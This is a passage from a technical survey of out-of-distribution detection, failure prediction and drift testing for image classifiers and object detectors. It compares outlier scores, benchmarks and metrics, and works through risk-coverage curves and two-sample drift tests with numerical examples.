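To test outlier scores, researchers train a classifier on part of one dataset, which they treat as normal. They mix the remaining images with images from other datasets, which count as outliers because they share no classes with the first. A CIFAR-10 classifier, for example, might be tested on photographs from CIFAR-100, which has a hundred other classes, or on pictures of house numbers. The researchers then score every image and use AUROC or FPR95 to measure how well the scores separate the normal images from the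 outliers.

*OpenOOD* (2022) made this procedure a common standard, with code for 35 methods and four normal datasets: handwritten digits, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Its near outliers differ from the normal images only in their classes, while its far outliers also differ obviously in style. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) added results for nearly 40 methods on ImageNet. Developers of new methods still use the standard. For example, *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) compares its method with 22 earlier ones, using results from the original papers and the OpenOOD leaderboard.

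FPR95 figures copied from different papers are not always comparable. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, found two definitions in use. Some papers report the share of outliers accepted, as defined earlier, while others report the share of normal inputs flagged when the threshold catches 95% of outliers. For one simulated detector, the two shares were 80% and 46%. The second definition also requires a separate threshold for each outlier dataset, whereas an operator has to choose one threshold for all inputs. AUROC is the same whichever group counts as positive, so it is safer for comparing papers.

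But AUROC only measures ranking. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues simulated two detectors with a perfect AUROC, one with a wide gap between normal and outlier scores and the other with almost none. With the narrow gap, a slightly misplaced threshold would cause many errors. They suggest averaging the false alarm rate and the miss rate over all thresholds between 0 and 1, which gives 5% for the wide gap and 43% for the narrow one. This measure requires scores on a common scale, because stretching the scores changes the average even when the ranking stays the same.

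### Results for near and far outliers

Krumpl and colleagues compared their own method, PRISM, with 22 other scores. The table shows the AUROC of eight scores on a CIFAR-10 classifier, averaged over two near datasets (CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet) and four far ones (digits, house numbers, textures and scenes). FeatNorm measures the size of the outputs from one selected block of layers.

| Score | Near outliers | Far outliers |
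|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.880 | 0.907 |
| Energy | 0.874 | 0.911 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.842 | 0.898 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.908 | 0.932 |
| ViM | 0.888 | 0.934 |
| SCALE | 0.822 | 0.860 |
| FeatNorm | 0.855 | 0.956 |
| PRISM | 0.892 | 0.951 |

The nearest-neighbour score, from 2022, had the highest AUROC on near outliers of all 23 scores, and MSP, from 2016, beat several newer methods. FeatNorm did best on far outliers but did worse than MSP on near ones.

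The labels "near" and "far" only roughly predict how hard outliers are to detect. The scene photographs count as far outliers, but they were about as hard to detect as the near outliers from Tiny ImageNet. Krumpl and colleagues also tested the CIFAR-10 classifier on images from industrial food inspection, which look nothing like its training photographs. Energy reached an AUROC of 0.784 on them, compared with 0.862 on CIFAR-100, while PRISM separated them perfectly.

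Near outliers are harder to detect with ImageNet as the normal dataset. PRISM had an AUROC of 0.688 on SSB-Hard, a dataset of classes that closely resemble ImageNet's. A variant of the Mahalanobis score that subtracts the distance to the training data as a whole reached 0.755, which means that when given one outlier and one normal input, it still rated the normal input as more unusual about a quarter of the time.

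### How training changes the ranking

Most comparisons test every score on the same few networks. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) instead tests scores on 56 versions of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, all trained on ImageNet but with different recipes. The recipes included training on altered or blended images, training on adversarial images, longer schedules, and a first stage of training without labels, and none aimed to improve outlier detection.

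The study applied 21 scores to each network and tested them on eight outlier datasets: two near, three far, two containing digits and clothing, and one containing artificial images that imitate faults such as a broken sensor. For scores with adjustable settings, it used new settings chosen on a validation set that included outliers, so an operator without outliers for tuning might get worse results.

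Earlier studies had found that more accurate classifiers were also better at detecting outliers. Krumpl and colleagues found this only up to an accuracy of 76.2%, that of the original ResNet-50. The rank correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.38 below that level and −0.08 above it. Adversarially trained networks make up most of the lower range, so the positive correlation there may partly reflect that kind of training. The negative correlation above 76.2% is very weak, and the decline in AUROC differs greatly between scores. It was pronounced for SCALE and ReAct but negligible for GRAM, which checks whether features at each layer occur together as they do in training data.

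The ranking of outlier scores depends on the network. In an analysis of variance, the type of outlier accounted for 34% of the variation in AUROC, and the combination of network and score accounted for 21%. Without the near outliers, which were hard to detect with any score, the combination accounted for 33%.

SCALE still had the best average rank across the 56 networks, 5.15 out of 21, but its results varied widely. Like ReAct and ASH, it performed at or near its best on the original ResNet-50, the network researchers usually use to develop and test such methods. GRAM had an average rank of 6.54 and was more stable, with an average AUROC only 1.7 percentage points lower than on the original network.

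Krumpl and colleagues attribute the decline to strong regularisation. Recipes that blend training images, for example, compress the embeddings and narrow the range of the largest logits, so normal inputs and outliers overlap more. Scores that depend on unusually large activations then lose much of their signal.

In the PRISM comparison, which used an ImageNet ResNet-50 trained with a newer recipe, SCALE had an average AUROC of 0.69 across near, far and very distant outliers, while energy had only 0.42. Guglielmo and Masana had measured 0.90 for SCALE on an older ImageNet network. The two studies used different outlier datasets, so the recipe may not explain the whole gap.

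Krumpl and colleagues consider the leading methods on established benchmarks to be reliable for networks with standard training. For networks with heavy regularisation or a custom training recipe, they recommend scores that use distances or feature statistics, such as nearest neighbour or GRAM, or a test on the network itself. The main study covers only one architecture, but they report similar results from a preliminary test on vision transformers.

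### Medical and industrial images

Changing the kind of image can have an even larger effect. *SABRE* (Wisell and Sekeh, 2026) kept the network fixed and changed only the data. It compared nine scores using CLIP, a network that represents images and text in the same space. For natural images, the normal data were 100 ImageNet classes, and the outliers in the example below were photographs of plants and animals. For colorectal tissue, the normal data were five tissue types, and the outliers were other tissue types.

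| Score | AUROC on natural images | AUROC on colorectal tissue |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.879 | 0.299 |
| Energy | 0.985 | 0.436 |
| Similarity to class names | 0.977 | 0.312 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.931 | 0.796 |

An AUROC of 0.299 means that the normal tissue usually got the more outlying score. Each test used only 250 normal images and 250 outliers, so a useless score could easily have an AUROC anywhere between 0.45 and 0.55. Energy is just outside that range, but MSP and similarity to class names clearly ranked the images in the wrong order. On tissue from an unrelated source, none of the nine scores had an AUROC above 0.542.

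SABRE tries to solve this by testing each score on a small labelled sample from the new domain. A score with AUROC A gets the weight max(0, 2A − 1), so a score of 0.796 gets a weight of about 0.59 and any score below 0.5 gets none. Language models then choose which scores to compute for each image. The final AUROC was 0.763, but choosing scores at random with the same weights gave 0.766, so the improvement comes from the weights. Fifty labelled examples were enough in this test, but they had to include outliers from the new domain, which an operator may not have before deployment.

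Krumpl and colleagues found similar reversals on larger medical and industrial benchmarks. These figures are averages over near, far and very distant outliers.

| Normal images | MSP | Energy | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbour | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue samples | 0.642 | 0.665 | 0.781 | 0.762 | 0.920 |
| Surgical video | 0.400 | 0.329 | 0.737 | 0.511 | 0.926 |
| Wheat on a sorting line | 0.399 | 0.261 | 0.986 | 0.888 | 0.996 |
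| Mixed food products | 0.906 | 0.941 | 0.890 | 0.899 | 0.901 |

Scores based on embeddings usually carry over to new tasks better than scores based on logits, but there are exceptions. Energy did better than Mahalanobis and PRISM on mixed food products, and the nearest-neighbour score did about as well as guessing on surgical video. FeatNorm, the best score for far outliers on CIFAR-10, averaged 0.36 on the industrial tasks. The best score can differ even between two tasks from the same industrial collection, so knowing the general type of image is not enough to choose one.

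### Object detection

An object detector draws a box around each object it finds in an image and assigns the object a class. It discards boxes when its confidence is too low, and only the remaining boxes get an outlier score. An unknown object gets no score if the detector doesn't draw a box around it.

Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025), in *FindMeIfYouCan*, point out that the usual benchmark for object detection hides these omissions because it computes AUROC and FPR95 only over the boxes a detector draws. One detector drew no box in 59% of the images in one outlier dataset, so those images had no effect on its result.

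Their new benchmark also counts how many labelled unknown objects the system finds. One set of detectors was trained on 20 everyday classes, such as dogs and televisions, and its near outliers included foxes and laptops. Another set was trained on driving scenes, and its outliers formed a "farther" group. The researchers adapted common outlier scores, including MSP, energy, Mahalanobis and ViM, to work on individual boxes.

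The systems missed most unknown objects, correctly identifying on average about 14% of the near ones. They identified about 9% of the farther group with scores based on embeddings or earlier layers, and about 3% with scores that used the detector's outputs alone or combined them with embeddings. AUROC showed no clear trend between the groups.

Near objects were easier to find than far ones, although they were also more often mistaken for a known class. In image classification, near outliers are usually harder to detect. The difference makes sense because a detector trained on dogs may well draw a box around a fox but miss an object unlike anything in its training data. The figures for the farther group need some caution, since its detectors were also less accurate on their own known classes. The results also depend on the confidence cut-off, since lowering it would leave more boxes to score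 and might uncover more unknown objects.

### Known classes among the outliers

A benchmark is contaminated if some of its "outlier" images contain classes that the model was trained on. Suppose 200 of 1,000 outlier images contain a known class and look just like normal images. A perfect detector would rank the other 800 correctly but do no better than chance on these 200. Its AUROC would be 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90. A detector that merely picked up on the outlier dataset's camera or image format could reach 1.00, so a contaminated benchmark can score a worse detector higher.

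Montoya and colleagues found many such cases in the older object-detection benchmark. People, a known class, appeared in the outlier images, and some of them had no label. Dining tables, also a known class, appeared under labels for the spoons, glasses and food on them. The benchmark treated every box in an outlier image as an error, so a system lost points for correctly labelling a person and accepting the label. The researchers removed the labelled overlaps automatically, then inspected the remaining images by hand.

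The same problem affects image classification. Bitterwolf and colleagues reported in *In or Out? Fixing ImageNet Out-of-Distribution Detection Evaluation* (2023) that more than half of the images in some outlier datasets for ImageNet contained a known class. They built a replacement, NINCO, and checked each image individually. OpenOOD now includes NINCO in its near outliers for ImageNet. Some ambiguity remains in the benchmarks. Krumpl and colleagues found that many of PRISM's errors on OpenOOD came from overlapping classes, or from images in which the unfamiliar object was a small part of an otherwise familiar scene.

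### Whether a classifier can answer the question at all

Better data and better formulas may not be enough to separate unusual inputs. Li and colleagues argue that neither embeddings nor logits measure where an input came from, because the classifier has only learned to separate its known classes. A classifier of cats and dogs may therefore label an aeroplane a dog with high confidence if the aeroplane has the features that separate dogs from cats.

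The basic problem with embedding scores is that the embeddings of normal inputs and outliers can overlap, as in the earlier example of dogs and cats. Li and colleagues tested how common this is in four ImageNet networks by training a linear classifier to separate the embeddings of normal images from those of outliers. Even with the advantage of training on the outliers, which no real detector has, the classifier could not fully separate the hardest near outliers from normal images. Li and colleagues call the remaining error irreducible, which is a little too strong because a non-linear classifier might do better.

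Even if the embeddings do contain the difference, a detector may not use the directions that show it. When Li and colleagues used the outliers to choose which directions to keep, the Mahalanobis score improved by more than 10 percentage points on average. But in one network, the directions that helped with one outlier dataset made the score worse on two others. An operator who doesn't know which outliers will arrive can't choose directions this way.

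Logit scores can flag normal images that are ambiguous, such as a photograph of a laptop on a desk, which has two correct ImageNet labels. They separated normal images with several correct labels from near outliers with an AUROC of only about 0.6. They also miss outliers that have confident logits. Networks were as confident about pictures of striped textures as about normal images, so the scores did little better than guessing. Across 14 ImageNet networks, logit-score thresholds that accepted 95% of normal images also accepted more than 60% of outliers on average.

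Li and colleagues also tested a language model that predicts whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. With the same kind of threshold, it accepted over 95% of inputs from one outside dataset and over 92% from another. The first dataset has the same task with different sentences, so accepting its inputs may do no harm if the model answers them correctly.

They then tried the usual remedies:

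- **Combining scores.** Adding MSP to the Mahalanobis score helped some networks with textures but gave no clear advantage on two other outlier datasets.
- **Outlier exposure.** This improved detection of most new classes, though not of handwritten digits. It also reduced accuracy on altered images of known classes by more than 10%, probably because the network had learned to be unsure about anything unfamiliar.
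- **Ensembles and Bayesian methods.** These measure how uncertain the network's parameters are, given limited training data. That uncertainty shrinks as normal data accumulate, but the outliers don't go away. In an experiment with aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, detection got worse as the training set grew.
- **An extra class for "anything else".** A network learned keyboards and porcupines as known classes, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of anything else. It then put bottles and cans in the extra class but failed on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.
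- **Larger networks and more data.** Both helped, but even the largest network, pre-trained on images from across the internet, left an error of more than 5% on the linear test.

Density models also have this problem, because the model that best describes normal data isn't necessarily the best detector. Li and colleagues give an example in which normal inputs are numbers from a bell curve centred on 0 and outliers come from an identical curve centred on 2. The correct density model flags numbers far from 0 in either direction, so it wrongly flags normal inputs around −2. Its AUROC is about 0.86. A badly wrong model, centred far below 0, gives larger numbers higher outlier scores and reaches 0.92, the best possible result. But nobody would know to prefer that model without knowing where the outliers lie.

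### What a narrower task makes possible

An operator can accept most of this argument and still use outlier scores, because many applications need to detect only a restricted kind of outlier. In the PRISM comparison, the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.970 on an almond-sorting line. The score is useful there as long as the foreign objects that turn up resemble those in the test, even if it can't recognise every possible distribution. Li and colleagues accept that an extra class works if its training examples represent the later outliers, and that pre-training on many classes generally helps. But they doubt that operators can often get such representative examples, and give driving as a case where the outliers are different each time.

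Fang and colleagues examined the same limits mathematically in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022). They asked whether a training procedure that receives only labelled normal examples can, given enough of them, get arbitrarily close to the performance of the best detector in a chosen family. The procedure must do this for every combination of normal data and outliers that the problem allows.

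If the outliers can come from any distribution, no procedure can learn a near-optimal detector from normal inputs alone, except in trivial cases. Part of the reason is that normal inputs and outliers can overlap. Suppose a faint shadow on an X-ray sometimes appears in healthy lungs and sometimes in patients with a new disease. Whether the detector should flag it depends on how common each case is, and a detector trained only on healthy X-rays cannot learn that. Learning is therefore possible only if a single detector can come arbitrarily close to the best result on normal inputs and on outliers at the same time.

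Even when normal inputs and outliers never overlap, learning remains impossible if the family of detectors has limited flexibility, as any neural network of fixed size does, and can accept infinitely many inputs as normal. But Fang and colleagues also prove that learning is possible under narrower conditions. In one case, there are only finitely many possible inputs, normal inputs and outliers never overlap, and the family is flexible enough to mark any set of inputs as normal. The procedure can then treat every input in its training examples as normal and everything else as an outlier. With enough examples, the training set will include nearly every normal input that is likely to occur.

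Digital images of a fixed size meet the first of these conditions, but there are far too many possible images for this to help in practice. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, the size used in CIFAR-10, has 3,072 values, each from 0 to 255, so the number of possible images has about 7,400 digits. A detector trained on 50,000 of them has to rely on assumptions about which unseen images are normal, and the theorem does not establish which assumptions are right.

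## Whether flagged inputs are the ones a model gets wrong

An outlier score helps catch wrong answers only to the extent that unusual inputs are the ones the model gets wrong. Failure prediction targets all wrong answers, the right-hand column of the earlier two-by-two table, so a confident mistake on an ordinary X-ray counts as a miss. Some scores, such as MSP, can be used for both outlier detection and failure prediction, but a score that does well at one may do badly at the other.

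### Selective prediction and the risk-coverage curve

The usual way to act on such an estimate is selective prediction, in which the model answers only if a confidence score S is high enough:

answer if S(x) ≥ t, otherwise abstain

The share of inputs that the model answers is its coverage, and the error rate among those answers is its selective risk.

Suppose a classifier makes 1,000 predictions and 100 of them are wrong. The operator rejects the 200 predictions with the lowest confidence scores, which include 60 of the errors. That leaves 40 errors in 800 predictions, so the error rate falls from 10% to 5%. Rejecting 200 predictions at random would remove about 20 errors and leave about 80 in 800, which is still 10%. The improvement therefore comes entirely from how the score ranks the predictions. However, 140 of the rejected predictions were correct, and somebody may have to redo them.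 A score that ranked every error below every correct prediction would have removed all the errors by rejecting only 100 predictions.

A risk-coverage curve shows the error rate, or risk, at every coverage. The example is one point on the curve, at 80% coverage and 5% risk. Random rejection gives a flat line at 10% risk, while a perfect score gives a curve that falls from 10% risk at full coverage to zero at 90% coverage. The area under the curve (AURC) is the error rate averaged over all coverages, so lower is better. In this example, the AURC is 0.10 for random rejection and about 0.005 for a perfect score. Even a perfect score has an AURC above zero because some errors must remain when the model answers more than 90% of inputs.

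AUROC can also measure how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones, but it ignores how many wrong answers there are. This matters when a method changes the classifier as well as the score. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) compares ConfidNet with Monte Carlo dropout. ConfidNet adds a component to the classifier that learns to estimate the probability of the true class. Monte Carlo dropout runs the network 50 times with random parts switched off and averages the softmax outputs. On CIFAR-100, ConfidNet had the higher AUROC, but dropout made the classifier more accurate. Dropout therefore had the lower AURC, 0.067 compared with 0.073, and would let fewer errors through overall.

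### Specialised scores against softmax confidence

Jaeger and colleagues built a benchmark, FD-Shifts, because four research communities claimed to detect a classifier's failures but tested their methods separately. Research on outliers used new classes almost exclusively, while most of the other work used ordinary test images. FD-Shifts uses six datasets: wildlife photographs, microscope images of tissue, a regrouped version of ImageNet, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and house numbers. Depending on the dataset, the test images include:

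- ordinary images from the same source as the training data
- images with 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths
- unseen kinds of a known class, such as a species of ape that was missing from the training images but still has the correct label "ape"
- entirely new classes.

The researchers used a convolutional network to compare MSP with the largest logit, the entropy of the softmax output, several dropout scores, ConfidNet and two other trained confidence scores. They repeated part of the comparison on a vision transformer and added the Mahalanobis distance. None of the specialised scores beat MSP across the whole range. MSP or its dropout version was best or close to best on nearly everything except new classes. The table shows AURC as a percentage for the vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100.

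| Test images | MSP | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| Corrupted | 6.9% | 8.3% |
| Unseen kinds of a known class | 7.0% | 15.8% |
| New classes from CIFAR-10 | 23.8% | 21.9% |
| New classes from Tiny ImageNet | 25.5% | 22.2% |
| House numbers | 45.6% | 47.0% |

The Mahalanobis distance did better only on two of the three sets of new classes. For all three sets, the benchmark leaves out the classifier's mistakes on known classes, which are the errors an outlier score is most likely to miss.

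The general result had exceptions. On ordinary tissue images, ConfidNet had an AURC of 0.5%, compared with 1.0% for MSP, though results on that dataset varied a lot between training runs. On ordinary wildlife photographs, ConfidNet's AURC was 14.3% and MSP's was 6.2%.

Jaeger and colleagues also found that rounding error can make MSP look worse than it is. If the top logit is 18 above the others, the top probability is so close to 1 that it rounds to exactly 1 in 32-bit numbers. The same happens at a gap of 25, so both predictions get the same score. For the vision transformer on CIFAR-10, this lowered the AUROC for separating right from wrong answers from 0.95 to 0.86. Storing the logits as 64-bit numbers, or dividing them by a temperature before softmax, largely prevents the problem. Earlier papers that compared new scores with MSP on vision transformers may have understated MSP's performance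 for this reason.

### Judging a monitor by the errors it catches

Guérin and colleagues published a similar criticism in the same month. They studied runtime monitors, components that can reject a network's output while the system is running, and argued that a monitor should reject wrong predictions and accept right ones, regardless of where the input came from. They call this out-of-model-scope detection. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to set a monitor's threshold, uses the same definition.

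Whether monitors are judged on detecting outliers or errors affects which one looks best. Guérin and colleagues ranked six monitors by each criterion across 54 scenarios, and the two rankings differed. Outside-the-Box, which draws the smallest box around the training embeddings of each class and rejects anything outside, clearly caught the largest share of errors but did not stand out at catching outliers. For the other five monitors, the researchers used the threshold that worked best in each scenario. An operator would not know that threshold, so the comparison shows the best those monitors could achieve.

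The error-based definition also suggests building the monitor without the training images that the network misclassifies. One of Guérin and colleagues' networks misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images. The embeddings of such images often lie far from the rest of their class, so a few of them can stretch a box enough to admit many other errors. Leaving them out takes almost no extra work. When Guérin and colleagues did so, the average share of errors caught rose from 75% to 77%, and the share of rejections that were justified stayed at about 68%.

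Later work has mostly confirmed that maximum softmax probability (MSP) is hard to beat at predicting failures. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) compared scores on four datasets. Simple probability scores dominated at detecting wrong answers for both convolutional networks and vision transformers. On convolutional networks, scores based on the geometry of the embeddings became more competitive as the outliers moved further from the training data. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) reviews earlier evaluations and reports that elaborate alternatives rarely outperform MSP and other simple scores. It also cites a medical benchmark with shifted data where no single score was always best.

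The finding also applies only to classifiers. *CURE-OOD* (2026) tested outlier scores on models that predict patients' survival from scans. In these models, a larger logit means a higher risk of the event and has little to do with confidence. Scans taken with unfamiliar settings tended to get higher logits than normal scans, so a score that treats large logits as a sign of a normal input can rate the unfamiliar scans as more normal.

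### The trade-off between finding outliers and finding errors

Training pushes softmax probabilities towards the true probability of each class given the image, so the maximum softmax probability (MSP) should reflect how likely an answer is to be right. Many outlier scores do better than MSP on outlier benchmarks because they use other information, such as the overall level of the logits. Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, show that using this information can make them worse than MSP at telling right answers from wrong ones.

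The reason is that an outlier benchmark counts any flagged normal image as a false alarm, even if the classifier got it wrong and an operator would want it flagged. MSP may flag such an image because it gives low scores when the classifier is unsure. A new score can therefore do better on the benchmark without detecting any more outliers, by scoring misclassified normal images more like correctly classified ones. Xia and Bouganis found that energy did this. With photographs of plants and animals as the outliers, energy was better than MSP at separating outliers from all normal images, but its AUROC for separating them from correctly classified images was 0.941, compared with 0.942 for MSP.

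The next table gives results for a network that was trained on 200 ImageNet classes and has an error rate of 19%. The threshold for each score accepts 95% of correct answers. The outlier figures are averages over nine datasets.

| Score | Wrong answers accepted | Outliers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 52% | 43% |
| Entropy | 54% | 38% |
| Energy | 70% | 35% |
| ViM | 78% | 38% |
| SIRC (entropy and residual) | 54% | 30% |

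The better score depends on how common outliers are. In 10,000 normal images, this network makes about 1,900 errors, and energy accepts about 340 more of them than MSP does. Energy also accepts 8 fewer of every 100 outliers, so it would take about 4,200 outliers to offset the extra errors. Energy therefore lets fewer bad predictions through than MSP only if outliers make up more than about 30% of all inputs. This assumes that accepting an outlier is as harmful as accepting an ordinary error. An operator can decide how to weigh the two harms but usually doesn't know how many outliers to expect.

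SIRC, short for softmax information retaining combination, is Xia and Bouganis's attempt to reduce the trade-off. It starts from a softmax score S₁, which can be MSP or negative entropy, and uses a second score S₂ from the embedding to lower the result when the embedding looks unusual. One choice for S₂ is minus the residual from ViM. With MSP as S₁, the combined confidence is

C = −(1 − S₁) × (1 + exp(−b × (S₂ − a)))

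The constant a is three standard deviations below the average S₂ of normal images, and b is one divided by that standard deviation, so the operator can set both without outliers. For an image with an MSP of 0.90 and an average S₂, the exponential is 0.05 and C is −0.105. If the same image's S₂ were six standard deviations below average, the exponential would be about 20 and C would fall to −2.11, well below the −0.525 of an image with an MSP of 0.50 and an average S₂. C therefore ranks images with ordinary embeddings in almost the same order as MSP does, but an unusual embedding can outweigh high confidence.

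This design limits the damage when S₂ is useless. On frames from colonoscopy videos, the residual did worse than guessing. ViM, which subtracts the residual from its energy term, accepted 45% of these outliers, compared with 14% for energy alone. SIRC accepted 18%, about the same as entropy alone. By the same calculation as before, SIRC lets through fewer bad predictions than MSP once outliers make up about 3% of inputs. However, because the formula multiplies by 1 − S₁, an outlier with an MSP of 0.9999 and the same very unusual embedding gets a C of −0.002, so SIRC would still accept it.

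### Using two thresholds

SIRC merges two scores into one number. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) instead use separate thresholds, and the system accepts a prediction only if the outlier score and MSP both pass. They measure performance with an F1 score, which combines the share of accepted predictions that are right with the share of all normal inputs that the system accepts and answers correctly.

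On CIFAR-100, the best additional score raised the F1 from 67.4% to 67.7% with near outliers and from 57.0% to 59.2% with far outliers. Adding a score could not have lowered the F1 here, because the method picks the best pair of thresholds on the test data and can always set one of them to accept everything. In a fairer test, the thresholds were chosen using CIFAR-10 images as outliers and then applied to handwritten digits. Two thresholds gave an F1 of 26.0%, compared with 24.4% for MSP alone and 24.9% for ReAct alone. Thresholds chosen on the digits would have given 31.9%, so not knowing the outliers in advance reduced the F1 by more than the second score increased it.

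The same study tested SIRC on an ImageNet vision transformer, whereas Xia and Bouganis had tested it only on convolutional networks. All four versions of SIRC had a higher (worse) AURC than plain MSP, on both near and far outliers. In this experiment, better training helped more than any additional score. A recipe that combined stronger image alterations with more stable training raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 77.3% to 81.7%, and MSP alone then had an F1 of 70.7% with near outliers and 61.4% with far ones.

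### The case for flagging a correct answer

If a monitor's only purpose is to stop wrong answers, every correct answer it rejects is a loss. Guérin and colleagues call this a loss of availability, meaning the system is less often ready to give a correct answer. If a hospital's scanner produces inverted images that the model reads correctly, an outlier detector that flags every scan would make the model useless to that hospital.

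An operator doesn't know which answers are right when they arrive. At one step of the brightness experiment by Guérin and colleagues, 55% of the answers were still correct. Some of those may have been correct by luck, meaning that a slightly different photograph of the same object would have got a wrong answer. If nothing else separates the right answers from the wrong ones, it is sensible to treat the whole group alike. With a 45% error rate, reviewing every such photograph is worthwhile if a wrong answer costs more than about 2.2 times as much as a review, even though most reviews would only confirm the model's answer. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues recommend using an outlier score this way, as one input to deciding whether to discard a prediction, and note that the two kinds of mistake may have different costs.

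The argument for flagging outliers is stronger when nobody has tested the model on similar inputs. A risk-coverage curve describes only the mix of inputs in the test set. If an operator chose a threshold that gave 5% errors on X-rays from one hospital, that figure is not a reliable estimate for images from a new scanner, even if those images have a high MSP. The operator needs to know that the system has left its tested range, even if its first hundred answers there happen to be right. MSP is poorly suited to detecting this because, as Li, Lu and colleagues argue, being uncertain is not the same as being an outlier.

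The right response to a flagged input may also depend on why it was flagged. A hospital might send a doubtful but ordinary X-ray to a second radiologist, but test or retrain the model if the X-ray came from an unfamiliar scanner. Two separate scores distinguish these cases, whereas a merged score like SIRC does not. Xia and Bouganis see no need to distinguish outliers from ordinary errors because the system should reject both, which is true if rejection is the only possible response.

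Flagging every input from a new source is still a clumsy way to report that the source has changed. One alert, followed by an estimate of the model's accuracy on the whole batch, would give the operator the same warning, and the model could keep answering if the estimated accuracy was high enough.

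## Detecting drift and lost accuracy without labels

Some changes, such as a rise in the share of X-rays that show pneumonia, are visible only in a batch of inputs. Drift tests compare recent inputs, or the model's outputs for them, with earlier ones to find such changes. Other methods are designed to flag only the changes that reduce the model's accuracy, or to estimate that accuracy directly. None of these methods needs correct answers for the new inputs, but without those labels the operator can't fully check the assumption behind any conclusion about accuracy.

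### A two-sample test, step by step

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, treat drift detection as a two-sample test, which asks whether two sets of data could have come from the same distribution. A simple version for one feature, the average brightness of an X-ray, works as follows:

1. **Reference window.** The operator sets aside 1,000 normal X-rays that were not used in training.
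2. **Current window.** The operator collects the 1,000 most recent X-rays.
3. **Statistic.** The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test computes, for every brightness z, the share F(z) of images in each window that are no brighter than z. The statistic D is the largest gap between the two shares. If 50% of the reference images and 41% of the current ones fall below some brightness, and the gap is nowhere larger, D is 0.09.
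4. **Threshold.** Chance produces a gap even if nothing has changed. With windows of this size, D exceeds 0.061 about 5% of the time, so an operator who accepts a 5% false alarm rate would flag a D of 0.09.
5. **Correction for repeated testing.** An operator who tests 32 independent features in this way has an 81% chance of at least one false alarm. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which raises the threshold for D to about 0.085.

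The correction works regardless of how the features depend on each other, but it is conservative. It also has to account for repeated tests over time, because a daily test with a 5% false alarm rate causes about 18 false alarms a year. Correcting for 32 features on each of 365 days raises the threshold to 0.114, and the operator would then miss the change in brightness.

The test's results also depend on the period the reference data come from. If all the reference X-rays date from summer, the test may raise an alarm every winter. Always using the previous month's X-rays as the reference avoids this, but the test can then miss a slow change that adds up over a year.

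### Many features at once, and the model's outputs

Testing each feature separately misses changes in how features combine. Suppose half of a hospital's patients are over 65, and half of its X-rays come from portable scanners. If the hospital starts using the portable scanners mainly for older patients, the combinations of age and scanner type change even though both shares stay at half.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can detect this because it compares whole inputs. It converts the distance between two inputs into a similarity between 0 and 1, usually exp(−distance² / σ) for some constant σ, and computes

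MMD² = average similarity within the reference window + average similarity within the current window − 2 × average similarity between the windows

If the average similarity is 0.40 within each window and 0.35 between them, MMD² is 0.10. To test whether that is unusual, the operator pools the inputs from both windows, splits them at random into two new windows and recomputes MMD², perhaps 1,000 times. If only three of the random splits give 0.10 or more, chance is an unlikely explanation.

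MMD compares every pair of inputs, and two windows of 1,000 inputs together contain about 2 million pairs. It is also much worse at detecting changes when each input consists of thousands of numbers, as an image does. Rabanser and colleagues therefore reduced each image to a few numbers before testing. They tried several general-purpose methods that kept 32 numbers per image, as well as the classifier's own outputs.

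With three classes, a test on the outputs can consist of three Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests, one for each class's softmax probability. A cruder version counts only the predicted classes. Suppose the classifier labelled the 1,000 reference X-rays as 700 clear, 200 pneumonia and 100 collapsed lung, and the current ones as 660, 250 and 90. If nothing had changed, the best guess for both windows would be 680, 225 and 95. The chi-squared statistic squares each difference from those numbers, divides it by the expected count and adds up the results:

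2 × (20²/680 + 25²/225 + 5²/95) = 7.3

The 5% threshold for three classes is 6.0, so the operator would flag this window.

Rabanser and colleagues compared these tests on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, using samples of 10 to 10,000 images. They changed the data in several ways, such as adding noise, manipulating images to fool the classifier and removing images of one class. Tests on the outputs of a trained classifier worked best overall. The theory behind these output tests covers only label shift, where the mix of classes changes. This also changes the mix of predictions if the classifier distinguishes the classes well enough. In the experiments, the output tests also detected other kinds of shift.

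Output tests are convenient because the operator already has the data, but they can miss a change whose effects cancel out. If a new scanner causes the model to label 50 pneumonia cases as clear and 50 clear lungs as pneumonia, the total for each label stays the same while the model makes 100 more errors. Any method that reduces an image to a few numbers can hide a change in a similar way. Rabanser and colleagues suspect this is very rare unless someone is trying to evade the test.

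### Why harmless shifts become significant

A two-sample test asks whether anything has changed at all, and with enough data the answer is nearly always yes. Suppose the share of patients over 65 rises from 40% to 41%, and the classifier is 90% accurate on them and 92% accurate on everyone else. Its overall accuracy falls from 91.20% to 91.18%, which no hospital would notice. The standard error of the difference between the two shares, which is the typical size of a chance difference, depends on the number of X-rays n in each window:

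standard error = √(2 × 0.405 × 0.595 / n)

The p-value in the table is the probability of a difference of at least one percentage point if nothing had changed.

| X-rays in each window | Standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.2 points | 0.65 |
| 10,000 | 0.69 points | 0.15 |
| 100,000 | 0.22 points | 0.000005 |

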